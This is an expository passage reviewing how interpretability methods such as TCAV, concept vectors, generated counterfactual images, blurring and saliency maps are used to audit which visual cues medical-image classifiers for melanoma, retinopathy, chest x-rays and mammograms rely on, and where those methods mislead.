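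In this experiment, however, the researchers could separate the two cues completely, because their example images for the caption contained only the caption and scrambled pixels. There are no comparable images for streaks, which are always photographed with a mole around them.

### Medical networks that seem to follow the textbook

Lucieri and colleagues applied TCAV to one of the seven networks in a system that had achieved the best AUC for melanoma, 0.874, in a 2017 international challenge. The network was trained on 9,640 images to distinguish melanomas, ordinary moles (nevi) and seborrheic keratoses, which are harmless growths. The indicator labels came from two image collections annotated by experts. Derm7pt supplied 823 images labelled for the signs in the seven-point checklist. PH2 had only 200 images, but its labels also covered asymmetry and colour.

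For each indicator, the researchers fitted 20 CAVs on different samples of the images. For comparison, they fitted 50 random CAVs to randomly labelled images of other skin conditions. All the classifiers for derm7pt indicators separated the images significantly better than the random ones did. On PH2, many were close to the random level, which the researchers attribute to the small number of examples. They dropped every indicator with an accuracy below 55%.

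The indicators raised or lowered the scores almost exactly as a dermatologist would expect. On derm7pt, typical pigment networks, regular streaks, and regular dots and globules raised the score for a nevus. Atypical pigment networks, irregular streaks, irregular dots and globules, regression structures and the blue-whitish veil lowered it. These effects were reversed for the melanoma score. On PH2, asymmetry and three or more colours also raised the melanoma score. Lucieri and colleagues conclude that the neural network "indeed makes use of disease-related concepts in the correct way".

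Some indicators are quantities, such as the size of a cell's nucleus. For these, Graziani, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2020), in *Concept attribution*, replaced the classifier with a regression, whose vector points in the direction in which the measured value rises. They studied a network that recognised breast cancer in small patches of microscope images with 92% accuracy, and fitted the vectors on 300 other patches in which people had outlined the nuclei. In the deepest layer they examined, the regressions explained 60% to 70% of the variation in four measures of the nuclei, provided that the researchers first reduced each filter's output to its maximum.

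They also proposed an alternative to the TCAV score, which multiplies the quality of the regression by the average derivative μ and divides by the standard deviation σ of the derivatives:

Br = R² × μ / σ

They then rescale the results so that the largest has a size of 1.

| Measure of the nuclei | TCAV score | Br |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| Contrast of the texture | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| Uniformity of the texture | 0.05 | −0.53 |
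| Similarity of neighbouring pixels | 0.01 | −1.00 |

Uneven texture raised the cancer score and smooth texture lowered it, which fits the guidelines, since pathologists look for irregular nuclei. The evidence for area is much weaker. According to the TCAV score, larger nuclei raised the cancer score in only a third of the patches, yet Br is slightly positive, which is possible if the increases were larger than the decreases. Neither the TCAV score nor Br measures the size of an effect, since μ / σ would stay the same if every derivative were a thousand times smaller.

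For retinopathy of prematurity, an eye disease of premature babies, the same researchers predicted measures of the blood vessels from a network's activations with an R² of up to 0.80. They fitted these regressions to healthy and severely diseased eyes together, so the activations could be predicting the measures partly through the diagnosis.

Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to a network that graded another eye disease, diabetic retinopathy, from 0 to 4. For grade 4, the appropriate signs had high scores and an irrelevant one had a low score. For grade 1, contrary to the textbook, a kind of aneurysm more typical of grade 2 also had a fairly high score. The network often mistook grade 1 for grade 2, and the doctor they consulted wanted it to give these aneurysms less weight.

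This explanation of the error seems sensible, but the TCAV score does not quite support it. The TCAV score implies that more aneurysms would raise the network's score for grade 1. To move an eye into grade 2, they would have to raise the network's score for grade 2 by more, and TCAV does not compare the sizes of these increases.

### When a CAV mixes two signs

All these results assume that the CAV for an indicator represents that indicator alone. Suppose a mole network has a layer with two activations. The first tracks how many colours a mole has and the second tracks irregular streaks. The melanoma score is twice the first activation, so its gradient is (2, 0) for every image. The true direction for streaks is (0, 1), and the network ignores them:

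(2, 0) · (0, 1) = 0

But moles with irregular streaks also tend to have more colours. In the example images, those with streaks might average four units more on the first activation and three units more on the second. If the remaining variation is equally large in both activations and independent, the best linear boundary lies at right angles to the line between the two averages. The CAV is then (4, 3) scaled to length 1, or (0.8, 0.6), and the derivative is

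(2, 0) · (0.8, 0.6) = 1.6

The derivative is positive for every melanoma, so the TCAV score for streaks is 1. Repeating the procedure with other images from the same collection would give nearly the same CAV, so it would not reveal the mistake. Random CAVs would have an average score of about 0.5, and the difference would be highly significant.

Matching the example images for colour would solve the problem. The two averages would then differ only in the second activation, so the CAV would be close to (0, 1). Small errors would tilt it to one side or the other, so repeated runs of TCAV would give a score of 0 about as often as 1.

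This is a serious problem for Lucieri and colleagues' conclusion. Irregular streaks, atypical networks and blue-whitish veils are all more common in melanomas than in nevi, which is why dermatologists use them. A CAV for any of these signs will therefore tend to partly align with whatever the network uses to recognise melanoma. The expected pattern of scores could appear even if the network used only one of the signs, or none.

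The random CAVs cannot rule this out. They came from random labels and from images that included neither melanomas nor nevi, so nothing made them point towards melanoma. A stricter control would shuffle each indicator's labels among images with the same diagnosis. Most signs of melanoma also raised the scores for seborrheic keratosis. Lucieri and colleagues cite evidence that some similar structures occur in these growths, but CAVs that pointed partly away from ordinary nevi could have produced the same result.

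Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, demonstrated such mixing, which they call entanglement, with artificial images of coloured shapes. They trained two networks to recognise striped triangles. Every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally common in the first network's training images, while only triangles could be red in the second's. In the first network, only stripes and triangles had consistently high TCAV scores. In the second, red did as well, although colour was irrelevant to the label.

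The second network found all 2,374 striped triangles in the test images, so the researchers think it unlikely that the network used red. Perfect answers do not quite prove this, since red might have raised the network's output score without changing any decision. Recolouring the triangles would have shown whether the network used red.

Graziani and colleagues report a clearer case of two indicators whose vectors lie along nearly the same line. In a network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the vector for how elongated a digit is and the vector for the length of its outline were 174 degrees apart, almost exactly opposite. An elongated 1 has a shorter outline than a round 0. A derivative along this line cannot show which of the two properties the network uses.

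The choice of images without the indicator matters too. *Looking into Concept Explanation Methods for Diabetic Retinopathy Classification* (2024) describes tests that use 20 different sets of these images for each indicator. This reduces the influence of any one unusual set, but it doesn't correct a bias that all the sets share, such as if their images come from healthier eyes.

### Other ways to get the wrong direction

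A CAV can point the wrong way even if the indicator correlates with nothing else. A classifier's weights are trained to separate two sets of images as cleanly as possible, and subtracting noise can help. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) illustrates this with simulated pairs of activations, in which the concept changed only the first but the same unrelated noise affected both. The classifier gave weight to the second activation to cancel the noise, so the CAV pointed away from the concept's true direction.

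In the same simulation, a vector recovered the true direction when it was based on how the activations change with the concept. This approach would not help in the example of streaks and colours, because both activations really differ between the two sets of images.

Sometimes no single direction in a network's activations corresponds to a concept. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) point out in *Concept Activation Regions* that nothing in training requires a network to arrange its activations so that a linear classifier can separate a concept it was never taught. For example, a layer could place tigers, lions, zebras and cows at the four corners of a square, with tigers and zebras at opposite corners. A straight line could then separate any one animal from the other three, but no straight line could separate the striped animals from the plain ones.

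Concept activation regions replace the concept activation vector (CAV) with a region that can have curved boundaries, so they can detect stripes that a CAV would miss. The method calculates the share of a class's images that fall inside the region. This calculation doesn't involve the later layers, so it measures whether the stripes are encoded and how they relate to the class, but not whether the output depends on them.

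### Layers, positions and another look at moles

TCAV results can also depend on the layer. Nicolson and colleagues proved that two CAVs from different layers can have the same effect on every input only if the layers in between compute a function of a particular form, roughly the sum of a linear function and one that repeats at regular intervals along the CAV. Real networks are unlikely to have this form.

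In one network trained on the artificial shapes, a cross seemed to raise the score for a class in one layer and lower it in the next, although the classifiers for the CAVs were more than 93% accurate in both. For 23% of the combinations of concept and class in the artificial images, and 14% in photographs, the apparent effect in at least a quarter of the layers was in the opposite direction from the effect in the rest.

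A CAV can also depend on where the concept appears in the example images. If the stripes are always on the left, the CAV can represent "stripes on the left" instead of stripes in general. Nicolson and colleagues deliberately made CAVs this way to show that a network trained to find striped triangles on the left responded differently to stripes on each side. If the concept appears in the same position by accident, the researcher may not notice that the CAV has a narrower meaning than its name.

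They then examined how these problems might affect a 2023 skin-cancer study by Yan and others. Its images were not public, so they trained their own network to recognise melanoma on ISIC 2019, and it reached an AUC of 0.91. For the CAVs, they used 12 clinical indicators from derm7pt, which Lucieri and colleagues had also used, and labelled three possible shortcuts by hand (rulers, dark corners and dark borders).

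The classifiers for the clinical indicators were only 50–65% accurate when the negative examples were random images. Their accuracy rose to 60–75% when the negative examples were images that experts had marked as lacking the relevant structure. The classifiers for the shortcuts reached 80–90%.

Atypical and irregular structures had high TCAV scores for melanoma, and many of the results agreed from layer to layer, which seemed reassuring. But among the more accurate CAVs, indicators with opposite meanings often had the most similar vectors. For example, the CAV for regular blood vessels was most similar to the CAV for irregular blood vessels. The two had the same negative examples, moles without visible vessels, so both vectors may partly have represented the presence of any vessels.

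Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of clinical CAVs could produce meaningful TCAV scores. Yet the scores agreed with textbook dermatology and hardly differed between the two sets. Lucieri and colleagues studied a different network and fitted their CAVs differently, so their CAVs may have been better. But agreement with dermatology is clearly not enough to show that a CAV represents the sign it is named after.

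The CAVs for the shortcuts were better, but the results were no clearer. Rulers appeared to raise the melanoma score at one layer and lower it at another. There was weak evidence that the network was sensitive to dark corners.

Nicolson and colleagues recommend fitting CAVs in several layers, checking whether the CAVs for related indicators are as similar as one would expect, and mapping which parts of the image contribute to each CAV. They say Lucieri and colleagues' study could have benefited from all three checks, and Graziani and colleagues' from the second, which tests for entanglement. These checks can expose a bad CAV, but a CAV that passes them may still mix the indicator with something nobody thought to compare.

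### Searching through thousands of words

TCAV tests only the indicators that a researcher thinks of and can illustrate with examples. Janizek, Xu and colleagues automated the search for indicators in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026). Large multimodal models, which take images and text and answer in words, do not learn from diagnosis labels alone, but they can rely on the same shortcuts as networks that do.

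The method, VCR, uses OpenCLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, to score how well each word in a list fits each image. The list contains up to 20,000 common English words, plus some medical terms. For each word, a linear regression then predicts these scores from the multimodal model's activations. The regression weights, scaled to length 1, are the CAV for that word.

The researchers calculate the derivative of the log-probability of an answer such as "malignant" along each CAV and average it over all the images. Unlike the TCAV score, this average reflects the size of the derivatives. They repeat the procedure on resampled images and keep only the words whose effect is significant after correcting for the number of words tested.

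To validate VCR, they trained copies of the model OpenFlamingo-4B on simple drawings with eight pairs of features, such as red or green and square or circular, and varied how well each feature predicted the label. They measured each feature's actual effect by comparing the model's outputs for balanced sets of drawings with and without it. Across 800 comparisons, the VCR scores had a correlation of 0.53 with these measured effects, accounting for a little over a quarter of the variation. The correlation was above 0.6 for six of the eight pairs. VCR failed on the two pairs that concerned position (left or right and top or bottom), for which saliency maps are better suited.

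A simpler method, which correlates OpenCLIP's ratings with the model's answers and ignores the activations, did slightly better on this test. It did much worse when the drawings used for the analysis differed from the training drawings. In the training drawings, one feature always matched the label, and a second appeared in 10% of the positive drawings and 90% of the negative ones. In the analysis drawings, the second feature appeared in 80% of the positive drawings and 20% of the negative ones. VCR gave the second feature the right direction in 92% of 60 trials, compared with 18% for the simpler method.

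"Right" here meant negative, as the training data would suggest. The other feature was enough to predict every label, so a model could have ignored the misleading one. Still, the difference between the methods is large, and it applies to a common situation, because hospitals often audit a model on patients who differ from those in its training data.

The researchers then asked another version of the model, OpenFlamingo-3B-Instruct, whether skin lesions were malignant. Adding examples to the prompt made it more accurate for people with dark skin but less accurate for people with light skin. VCR ranked "tattoo" or "purpura/petechiae" (small bleeds under the skin) among the top words in every condition except light skin with examples in the prompt. Most of the images that best matched these words showed dermatologists' blue or purple ink marks rather than tattoos or bleeds.

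To check this, Janizek and colleagues generated pictures of plain skin and added four purple dots to each. For dark skin, the dots raised the probability of "malignant" whether or not the prompt included examples. For light skin, they did so only when the prompt had no examples, as VCR had predicted. This is direct evidence that the output depends on purple dots, but the pictures contained no lesions, so the experiment does not show how much such dots would change the answer for a real tumour.

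For OpenFlamingo-4B, the words that lowered the probability of malignancy included "neck", "collar", "teeth" and "hair". The best-matching images showed faces, necks and scalps. The model also gave "malignant" a lower probability for pictures with either a face or a scalp in the background than for generated pictures of plain skin. A model with this bias could miss cancers on the head. The comparison does not show which part of a face or scalp matters, because a new background changes many things at once.

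Janizek and colleagues also asked OpenFlamingo-4B to distinguish normal from abnormal chest x-rays, using 200 of each. One of the top words for abnormal x-rays was "wiring", and the images that matched it best showed pacemaker wires, heart-monitor leads and other medical devices. They call this an obvious shortcut, but they did not add wires to an x-ray or remove them. Since the names "tattoo" and "hair" had both turned out to be misleading, the model's dependence on wires remains a hypothesis.

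## What do changed images show about the cues a network uses?

Adding wires to an x-ray, or removing them, would test that hypothesis directly. If x is the original image and x′ the changed copy, the effect of the change on a network f is

f(x′) − f(x)

This test doesn't require a direction in the activations that represents only wires, so a CAV that mixes two signs can't distort the result. Researchers can also see how the two images differ, which they can hardly do with two lists of activations.

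Sometimes the change happens before the picture is taken. *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024) explains that researchers discovered the influence of surgical ink by comparing a skin-cancer network's outputs for pictures taken before and after someone marked the patients' skin.

Researchers can't give a real mole an atypical pigment network, so most tests change the image instead, and they may change more than intended. Painting over a bone spur in an x-ray may also alter how wide the joint looks. If the network then gives a lower grade, either change could be the cause. The network may also respond to the painted patch itself, which may look unlike anything in a real x-ray. Painting a similar patch on a bone without a spur would show the effect of the patch, but not that of the altered joint.

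### Letting a generator choose the changes

A counterfactual image is a copy of an image, altered so that the network gives a different output. Researchers choose the output and look at what changed in the image, so they do not have to pick a cue in advance.

DeGrave, Janizek, Lee and the dermatologists Zhuo Ran Cai and Roxana Daneshjou audited five skin-lesion classifiers in this way. They first released the work as a preprint, *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023), and published the final version in Nature Biomedical Engineering that December as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers* (2023). DeGrave's thesis contains a revised and extended account, which gives the same figures as the preprint but words some of the conclusions more cautiously.

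Two of the classifiers came from phone apps, Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection (SSCD). DeepDerm and ModelDerm were academic classifiers, and SIIM-ISIC was a smaller copy of the winner of a 2020 competition. The researchers tested how well the five classifiers distinguished melanomas from similar-looking benign lesions. None performed satisfactorily on the only collection of images that was certainly new to all of them.

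For each classifier, the researchers trained one generator on 20,260 dermoscopic images and another on 889 ordinary photographs. The generator G receives an image x and a target c, which is one of ten equal ranges of the classifier's output, and returns an altered image G(x, c). Training minimises

L = L_real + 3 L_rec + L_target

L_target measures how far the classifier's output for the altered image is from the target. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish generated images from real ones, and L_real falls as the generator gets better at fooling it. L_rec penalizes the generator for changing x when the classifier's output for x already equals the target, and for failing to recover x from an altered version. The developers of the original technique had suggested a weight of 100 for L_rec, but DeGrave and colleagues lowered it until they could see the alterations.

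They also changed the discriminator. In the original technique, it compared images generated for a "malignant" output with real images that had received that output. The generator could pass this comparison by copying any feature common in those real images, even one the classifier didn't use. The new discriminator compares generated images with real images of every kind, so copying such features no longer helps.

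To test the new design, the researchers trained a classifier on ordinary images of skin lesions and then added a red dot to every melanoma image in the generators' training data. The classifier had never seen the dot and was unlikely to depend on it. A generator trained with the old discriminator altered the dot anyway, while one trained with the new discriminator did not.

DeGrave argues that every attribute that differs between the altered images therefore matters to the classifier. This goes somewhat further than the test supports, because a dot in the corner is easy to separate from a mole. The loss does not directly penalise an unnecessary change if the generator can undo it. For example, darker pigment might make a pigment network more visible, so a generator that darkened a mole to change the classifier's output would also alter the pigment network.

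### What two dermatologists noticed

A generator can leave traces on every image it produces, such as a slight loss of detail, and these could be mistaken for cues. The researchers therefore made two versions of each lesion, one meant to make the network output "benign" and one meant to make it output "malignant", and compared them with each other instead of with the original. Traces common to both versions do not show up as differences.

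They kept a lesion only if, for all five classifiers, both versions received the intended diagnosis and looked free of artifacts. This left 92 photographs, to which they added 100 dermoscopic images, making 960 pairs across the five classifiers. Cai and Daneshjou independently judged which image in each pair looked more like melanoma and recorded every difference they saw. Because both were members of the research team, it matters that they did not know which classifier a pair belonged to or which version was meant to be malignant. They described the differences in the first 100 pairs in their own words. These descriptions became a list of options for the remaining pairs, though they could still add new ones.

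Across all five classifiers, the researchers ranked the attributes by how often they differed. These were the ten that differed most often for each type of image.

| Location | Dermoscopic images | Ordinary photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Lesion | Darker pigment, number of colours, atypical pigment network, structureless areas, regression, blue-whitish veil | Darker pigment, number of colours, browner pigment, uneven pigment, redness, scale or crust |
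| Surrounding skin | Pinker colour, brown spots, hair, redness | Darker pigment, hair, redness, visible small blood vessels |

Darker pigment in the lesion was the most frequent difference for every classifier and both types of image. It appeared mainly in the malignant versions, as a dermatologist would expect, except when ModelDerm was tested on dermoscopic images, which it had never trained on. The malignant versions also usually had more colours. Atypical pigment networks appeared in the malignant dermoscopic versions for DeepDerm, Scanoma and SSCD. The preprint states that these three classifiers base their decisions partly on such networks, whereas the thesis says only that the images showed them.

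The surrounding skin had less consistent effects. Brown spots were associated with a malignant output for some classifiers and a benign output for others. Pinker skin made DeepDerm's output more benign and Scanoma's more malignant. Hair was usually associated with a benign output in dermoscopic images but sometimes with a malignant one in photographs. For Scanoma and ModelDerm, a net-like texture in the surrounding skin was associated with a benign output.

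Some of these attributes may carry medical information. Brown spots can be a sign of sun exposure, which increases the risk of melanoma, and hair can indicate where on the body a lesion is. The researchers thought the dependence on colour balance was almost certainly undesirable, because it probably came from differences in how clinics had taken or processed the images.

A classifier can also use a medical sign in the opposite way from doctors. ModelDerm classified one image of a melanoma as benign, and the altered image that it classified as malignant had lighter pigment, redder surrounding skin and less hair. Dermatologists do not normally take lighter pigment as evidence for melanoma.

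These results are less favourable than those of Lucieri and colleagues, who used TCAV and found that almost every sign affected their network's output in the expected direction. But Lucieri and colleagues tested only signs that dermatologists had already labelled in the images, so they could not have detected a response to hair or a pink tint. In the audit, agreement with dermatologists was also a poor guide to accuracy. Scanoma agreed best with Cai and Daneshjou about which image in a pair looked malignant, but other classifiers were better at detecting melanoma.

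### Shifting the colour of 20,260 images

The researchers wanted to confirm their findings by changing one attribute at a time. They knew of no reliable way to do this for most attributes, but a computer can shift an image's colour by an exact amount. They shifted all 20,260 dermoscopic images towards a range of hues. A pinker tint made DeepDerm's output more benign and Scanoma's more malignant, as in the generated images. The largest average change was a drop of 0.17 in DeepDerm's output, on a scale from 0 to 1.

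The experiment also shows that how often dermatologists note a difference does not measure how strongly it affects a classifier. The dermatologists noted a difference in pinkness most often for SIIM-ISIC, in 42% of its pairs, but DeepDerm responded most strongly to the colour shift. A generator may make a large, obvious change to a cue because the classifier is not very sensitive to it. The two dermatologists usually agreed on the direction of an attribute's effect but differed in how often they recorded the attribute.

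A similar test of brightness did not establish whether any of the classifiers depended on skin tone. In some malignant versions, especially for SIIM-ISIC, the surrounding skin was darker, which could reflect the lighting or the patient's skin tone. The researchers changed the brightness of the photographs in three ways, and the results varied considerably with the method.

The audit's best-supported finding is therefore about an unwanted cue. The evidence that the classifiers use atypical networks or regression comes only from the generators. DeGrave also lists several limits of the method. Dermatologists may overlook or be unable to describe patterns that only a network detects, and generators of this type may rarely change a lesion's size. The audit does not show how attributes interact, and it shows little about rare features such as stitches. Other experts might have noticed different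 attributes or grouped them differently.

### Classifiers with a known answer

Nobody knew in advance which cues the five classifiers used, so the audit could not show how often its method identifies them correctly. In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) tested a related method on classifiers they had trained to detect a particular sign.

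Researchers generated dermoscopic images with a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until an image remains. Seven numbers controlled each image, one for each sign in a version of the seven-point checklist. To test a sign, they raised its number from 0 to 1, kept the other six and the initial noise the same, and recorded how the classifier's output changed.

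The generated images had both of the problems described above. At first, about four in five had an average colour outside the range that covers 99% of real images. Adjusting the initial noise reduced this share to between 6.6% and 13.3%. The seven numbers also did not control the signs separately. When the researchers raised the number for pigmentation, a separate network's score for pigmentation rose by 3.2 standard deviations, but its score for blue-whitish veil rose by 7.2.

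Even a classifier that relies on a known cue is hard to make. To make one, the researchers trained a classifier to separate the images with the highest scores for blue-whitish veil from those with the lowest. Their method found that blood vessels and pigmentation affected this classifier more than the veil did, so it failed the validity rule they had set beforehand. But hardly any of the images had a veil, and the two groups differed by 1.22 standard deviations in blood vessels and only 0.33 in veil, so the classifier had probably not learned to detect veils at all.

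The researchers then paired images that differed in one sign and were similar in the other six. They trained 16 classifiers on such pairs, four for each of four signs. Changing the images identified the right sign for all 16, and TCAV did so for 11. The labels for these classifiers came from the same network that had labelled the generator's training images, so the researchers repeated the test for three of the signs with labels from another network. Changing the images identified the right sign for all 12 classifiers in that test.

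This is encouraging, but the test is easier than a real audit. A simple regression of the classifiers' outputs on the measured signs, without any changed images, also identified the right sign for all 16. In ordinary data, correlation between the signs misleads such a regression, but matching had removed most of that correlation here.

Rahman and colleagues also trained 18 classifiers on shuffled melanoma labels. Changing the signs had statistically significant effects on these classifiers too, although their labels contained no information about melanoma. A significant effect is therefore not enough to show that a classifier learned to use a sign from the diagnoses, so they compared the real melanoma classifiers with the shuffled ones.

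Raising the number for pigmentation increased the melanoma output in all 15 classifiers trained on one collection and all six trained on another. In the first group, the log-odds of melanoma rose by 3.12 on average, enough to raise an output from 5% to 54%. Relative to the normal spread of each classifier's outputs, the effect was about four times as large as in the shuffled classifiers. Regression structures also raised the output in the first group, but this result did not replicate in the second.

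The finding on pigmentation broadly agrees with the audit of five classifiers, in which darker pigment was the leading attribute. However, "pigmentation" in the checklist is not simply darkness, and the change that raised the output also made the images look more like lesions with a blue-whitish veil. Both studies support the claim that melanoma classifiers respond to a lesion's colour and pigment, but neither isolates a single dermoscopic sign.

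### Weaknesses of generated images

A sign may be missing from a set of counterfactual images because the generator cannot draw it, even if the network uses it. Maksudov, Curran and Mileo (2025), in *Towards generating more interpretable counterfactuals via concept vectors*, tried to exaggerate signs in chest x-rays. Their method worked fairly well for an enlarged heart, but often produced no meaningful change for smaller abnormalities. They suspected that the generator reproduced small details too poorly, and that small abnormalities vary too much in position.

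The realism of generated images is also hard to judge. In *Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification* (2026), a radiologist with over 35 years of experience rated 70 generated mammograms and 30 real ones without knowing which were which. Both kinds often received middling ratings, so some of the apparent flaws may have come from the original images. The researchers chose not to compare a classifier's predictions for the original and altered versions because they thought this would reveal little about what the classifier had learned.

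Changing one attribute at a time makes the result easier to read, but people still have to interpret the attribute. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang and Cole-Lewis, 2024) describes a generator that does this and ranks attributes by their effect on a classifier. Some of the attributes were known signs, such as the spoke-shaped opacities of a cataract. Another was thicker eyeliner, which went with a lower predicted level of haemoglobin, probably because women wear more make-up and tend to have less haemoglobin than men. Lang and Cole-Lewis treat such findings as hypotheses for further study, not as evidence of causes.

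*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) argues against using generators at all, because they explain one black box with another, which makes it hard to know whether a change reflects the classifier or the generator. Its method starts from an image that the classifier labels healthy and finds the most similar image that it labels diseased. The method identifies a minimal set of pixels in the diseased image that is enough for that diagnosis. It then moves the pixel values in a small area of the healthy image towards the values in that set until the classifier's label changes, enlarging the area if necessary.

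On brain scans and skin lesions, these changes were smaller than those made by generators. But Kelly and colleagues do not require the changes to look like disease. If an implausible grey patch changes a classifier's output to "tumour", developers learn about a weakness in the classifier, but not whether it uses the signs that a radiologist would look for in a real tumour.

Using a diffusion model as the classifier also avoids the need for a second network. The model reconstructs the image under each possible diagnosis and chooses the diagnosis that gives the smallest error. *Conditional Diffusion Models are Medical Image Classifiers* (2025) shows an example in which such a model turned a melanoma into a healthy lesion by changing its colour and intensity. This fits the other results on pigment, but it is only one example.

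### Blurring mammograms

Blur is much easier to control than a generated image because a formula determines which detail it removes. Makino and colleagues used blur in the comparison of radiologists and networks described earlier.

The five networks analysed all 720 exams at all nine levels of blur. The ten radiologists saw each exam only once, at a random level, because they might have remembered a cancer from a sharper version. A radiologist's results at two levels therefore came from different exams, some of which were harder than others. To separate the effect of the blur from such differences, the researchers fitted a statistical model:

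P(reader r calls breast n malignant at blur s) = σ( b_g + μ_n + γ_{s,g} + ν_{r,g} )

The function σ converts any number into a probability. The term b_g is a baseline for each type of lesion g, μ_n accounts for how suspicious a particular breast looks, and ν_{r,g} accounts for a reader's habits with that type of lesion. The term γ_{s,g} is the effect of blur s on lesions of type g, and a negative value means that the blur makes readers less likely to report cancer. The researchers also used the model to fill in the radiologists' missing answers so they could measure how well each group separated malignant from other breasts.

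For microcalcifications, blur made both groups perform worse. The radiologists got worse under mild blur and then levelled off, while the networks got worse only under strong blur. Makino and colleagues did not consider this difference enough to conclude that the two groups used different features.

Blurring worsened only the networks' performance on soft tissue lesions, even though the radiologists could see the stronger blur. Earlier research found that radiologists notice blurring from about 0.4 millimetres, and the strongest level here was 4 millimetres. The conclusion still held when the researchers left out the three mildest levels.

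Combining the two types of lesion hid this difference. The invented numbers below show how that can happen. For each type of lesion, they give the number of cancers that each group finds out of 30.

| Lesion | Radiologists, sharp | Radiologists, blurred | Networks, sharp | Networks, blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microcalcifications | 24 | 12 | 24 | 18 |
| Soft tissue | 24 | 24 | 24 | 18 |
| Both | 48 | 36 | 48 | 36 |

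The totals are identical, although the radiologists lose cancers of only one type and the networks lose cancers of both types. In the real study, only 62 of 1,440 breasts had cancer, including 26 with malignant microcalcifications and, by the researchers' count, 30 with malignant soft tissue lesions.

Seven radiologists also marked up to three of the most suspicious regions in each image of a smaller set of exams. The researchers then blurred only the inside of these regions, the outside, or the whole image, and ran the networks again. For soft tissue lesions, blurring the outside harmed the networks' performance about as much as blurring the whole image, while blurring the inside harmed it much less. However, the area outside the regions is usually much larger, so blurring it changes more of the image.

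The original networks had not been trained on blurred mammograms, so they might have done worse because the images were unfamiliar rather than because the blur had removed useful evidence. To test this, the researchers trained new networks on images with the same blur as the test images. For microcalcifications, these networks still did worse under strong blur, so the blur had removed useful information. For soft tissue lesions, they did equally well at every level of blur, so Makino and colleagues attribute most of the original networks' decline on these lesions to the mismatch between training and test images.

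The original networks' outputs depended on the fine detail, since removing it changed them. But the retraining weakens the idea that they had found evidence of cancer in soft tissue that radiologists overlook. They may instead have learned to process sharp images and failed when the images were no longer sharp. The radiologists had no equivalent retraining, though it could hardly have improved their results on soft tissue lesions.

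Blurring can show that a network depends on a pattern that no expert has noticed or could describe. The dermatologists could not have annotated such a pattern, even if a generator had altered it in every pair of images. But blurring a mole would soften its pigment network, its globules and the hair across it all at once. If a classifier's output then changed, the blur could not show which of them had mattered. A dermatologist comparing two versions of the mole could at least name the differences to test next.

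## Can an explanation name indicators that the decision does not use?

A diagnostic network may give doctors an explanation with its diagnosis, such as a highlighted area, a list of signs or a written reason. Any of these can be plausible without reflecting how the network reached the diagnosis. A highlighted area may be too vague to show which sign the network used, and a list or written reason may come from a part of the system that doesn't affect the diagnosis.

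### Heat maps

The simplest kind of heat map, or saliency map, uses the gradient. If s is the melanoma score and xᵢ the brightness of pixel i, the value of the map at that pixel is

Eᵢ = ∂s / ∂xᵢ

which is how fast the score changes as the pixel gets brighter. GradCAM, a popular alternative, uses the gradient at the last convolutional layer instead. In a common network such as ResNet-50, that layer divides an image of 224 by 224 pixels into a grid of only 7 by 7 cells, so the resulting map is coarse.

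Suppose such a map has a bright patch over a mole. The network may be using the mole's colour or its irregular border. But if a ruler lies right beside the mole, the mole and the ruler can fall in the same cell of the grid, so the bright patch could also mean that the network is using the ruler.

A finer map would show whether a network uses the ruler or the mole, but not which property of the mole it uses. For example, suppose a mole has two pixels with darkness p₁ and p₂, where p₁ > p₂. One network scores the total darkness, p₁ + p₂, and another scores how uneven the colour is, p₁ − p₂. Their gradients are (1, 1) and (1, −1). Many heat maps show only the size of each value, not its sign, so the two networks would produce identical maps.

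Some heat maps hardly depend on the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed two tests for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). One replaces the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output to the input, and redraws the map after each step. The other trains a second network on the same images with shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them. This network does no better than chance on new images. If its maps look like those of the properly trained network, the maps cannot explain anything about how the images relate to the correct labels.

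The researchers applied the tests to networks trained on photographs, handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. The table shows the results of randomising the networks' weights.

| Method | How it works | Effect of random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | As above | The map changes substantially |
| GradCAM | Takes the gradient at the last convolutional layer | The map changes substantially |
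| Guided backpropagation | Discards negative gradients on the way back through the network | The map hardly changes |
| Guided GradCAM | Multiplies GradCAM by guided backpropagation | The map hardly changes |
| Gradient × input | Multiplies the gradient by the pixel values | The signs change, but the map looks similar |
| Integrated gradients | Adds up gradients over scaled copies of the image, then multiplies by the pixel values | The signs change, but the map looks similar |

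Multiplying the gradients by the pixel values explains the last two results. In a picture of a white digit on black, the background pixels are zero, so the product is zero there whatever the weights are. With pixel values of (0, 0, 5, 5) and gradients of (2, −1, −3, 1) from a random network, the map is (0, 0, −15, 5), which is non-zero only on the digit. For a photograph of a bird, Adebayo and colleagues could still make out the bird in the map after randomising several blocks of layers.

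They also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, an untrained program that outlines the objects in a picture. Its outlines looked very similar to the maps from guided backpropagation. A map of this kind might trace the heart in a chest x-ray simply because the heart has an edge, and the heart would seem a sensible reason for diagnosing an enlarged heart.

The 2024 review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* notes that guided backpropagation and guided GradCAM had done well on other measures of quality. Passing the two tests is also only a minimum requirement, because a method that highlighted a different arbitrary spot for every set of weights would pass both.

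### Heat maps on chest x-rays

Radiologists can mark where the disease is in a medical image, which gives researchers another way to check a heat map. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020) evaluated eight popular methods on networks trained with x-rays of pneumonia and collapsed lungs. Each method failed at least one of four criteria for trustworthiness. The paper also cites a study in which showing clinicians a heat map along with the network's prediction improved their readings no more than showing them the prediction alone.

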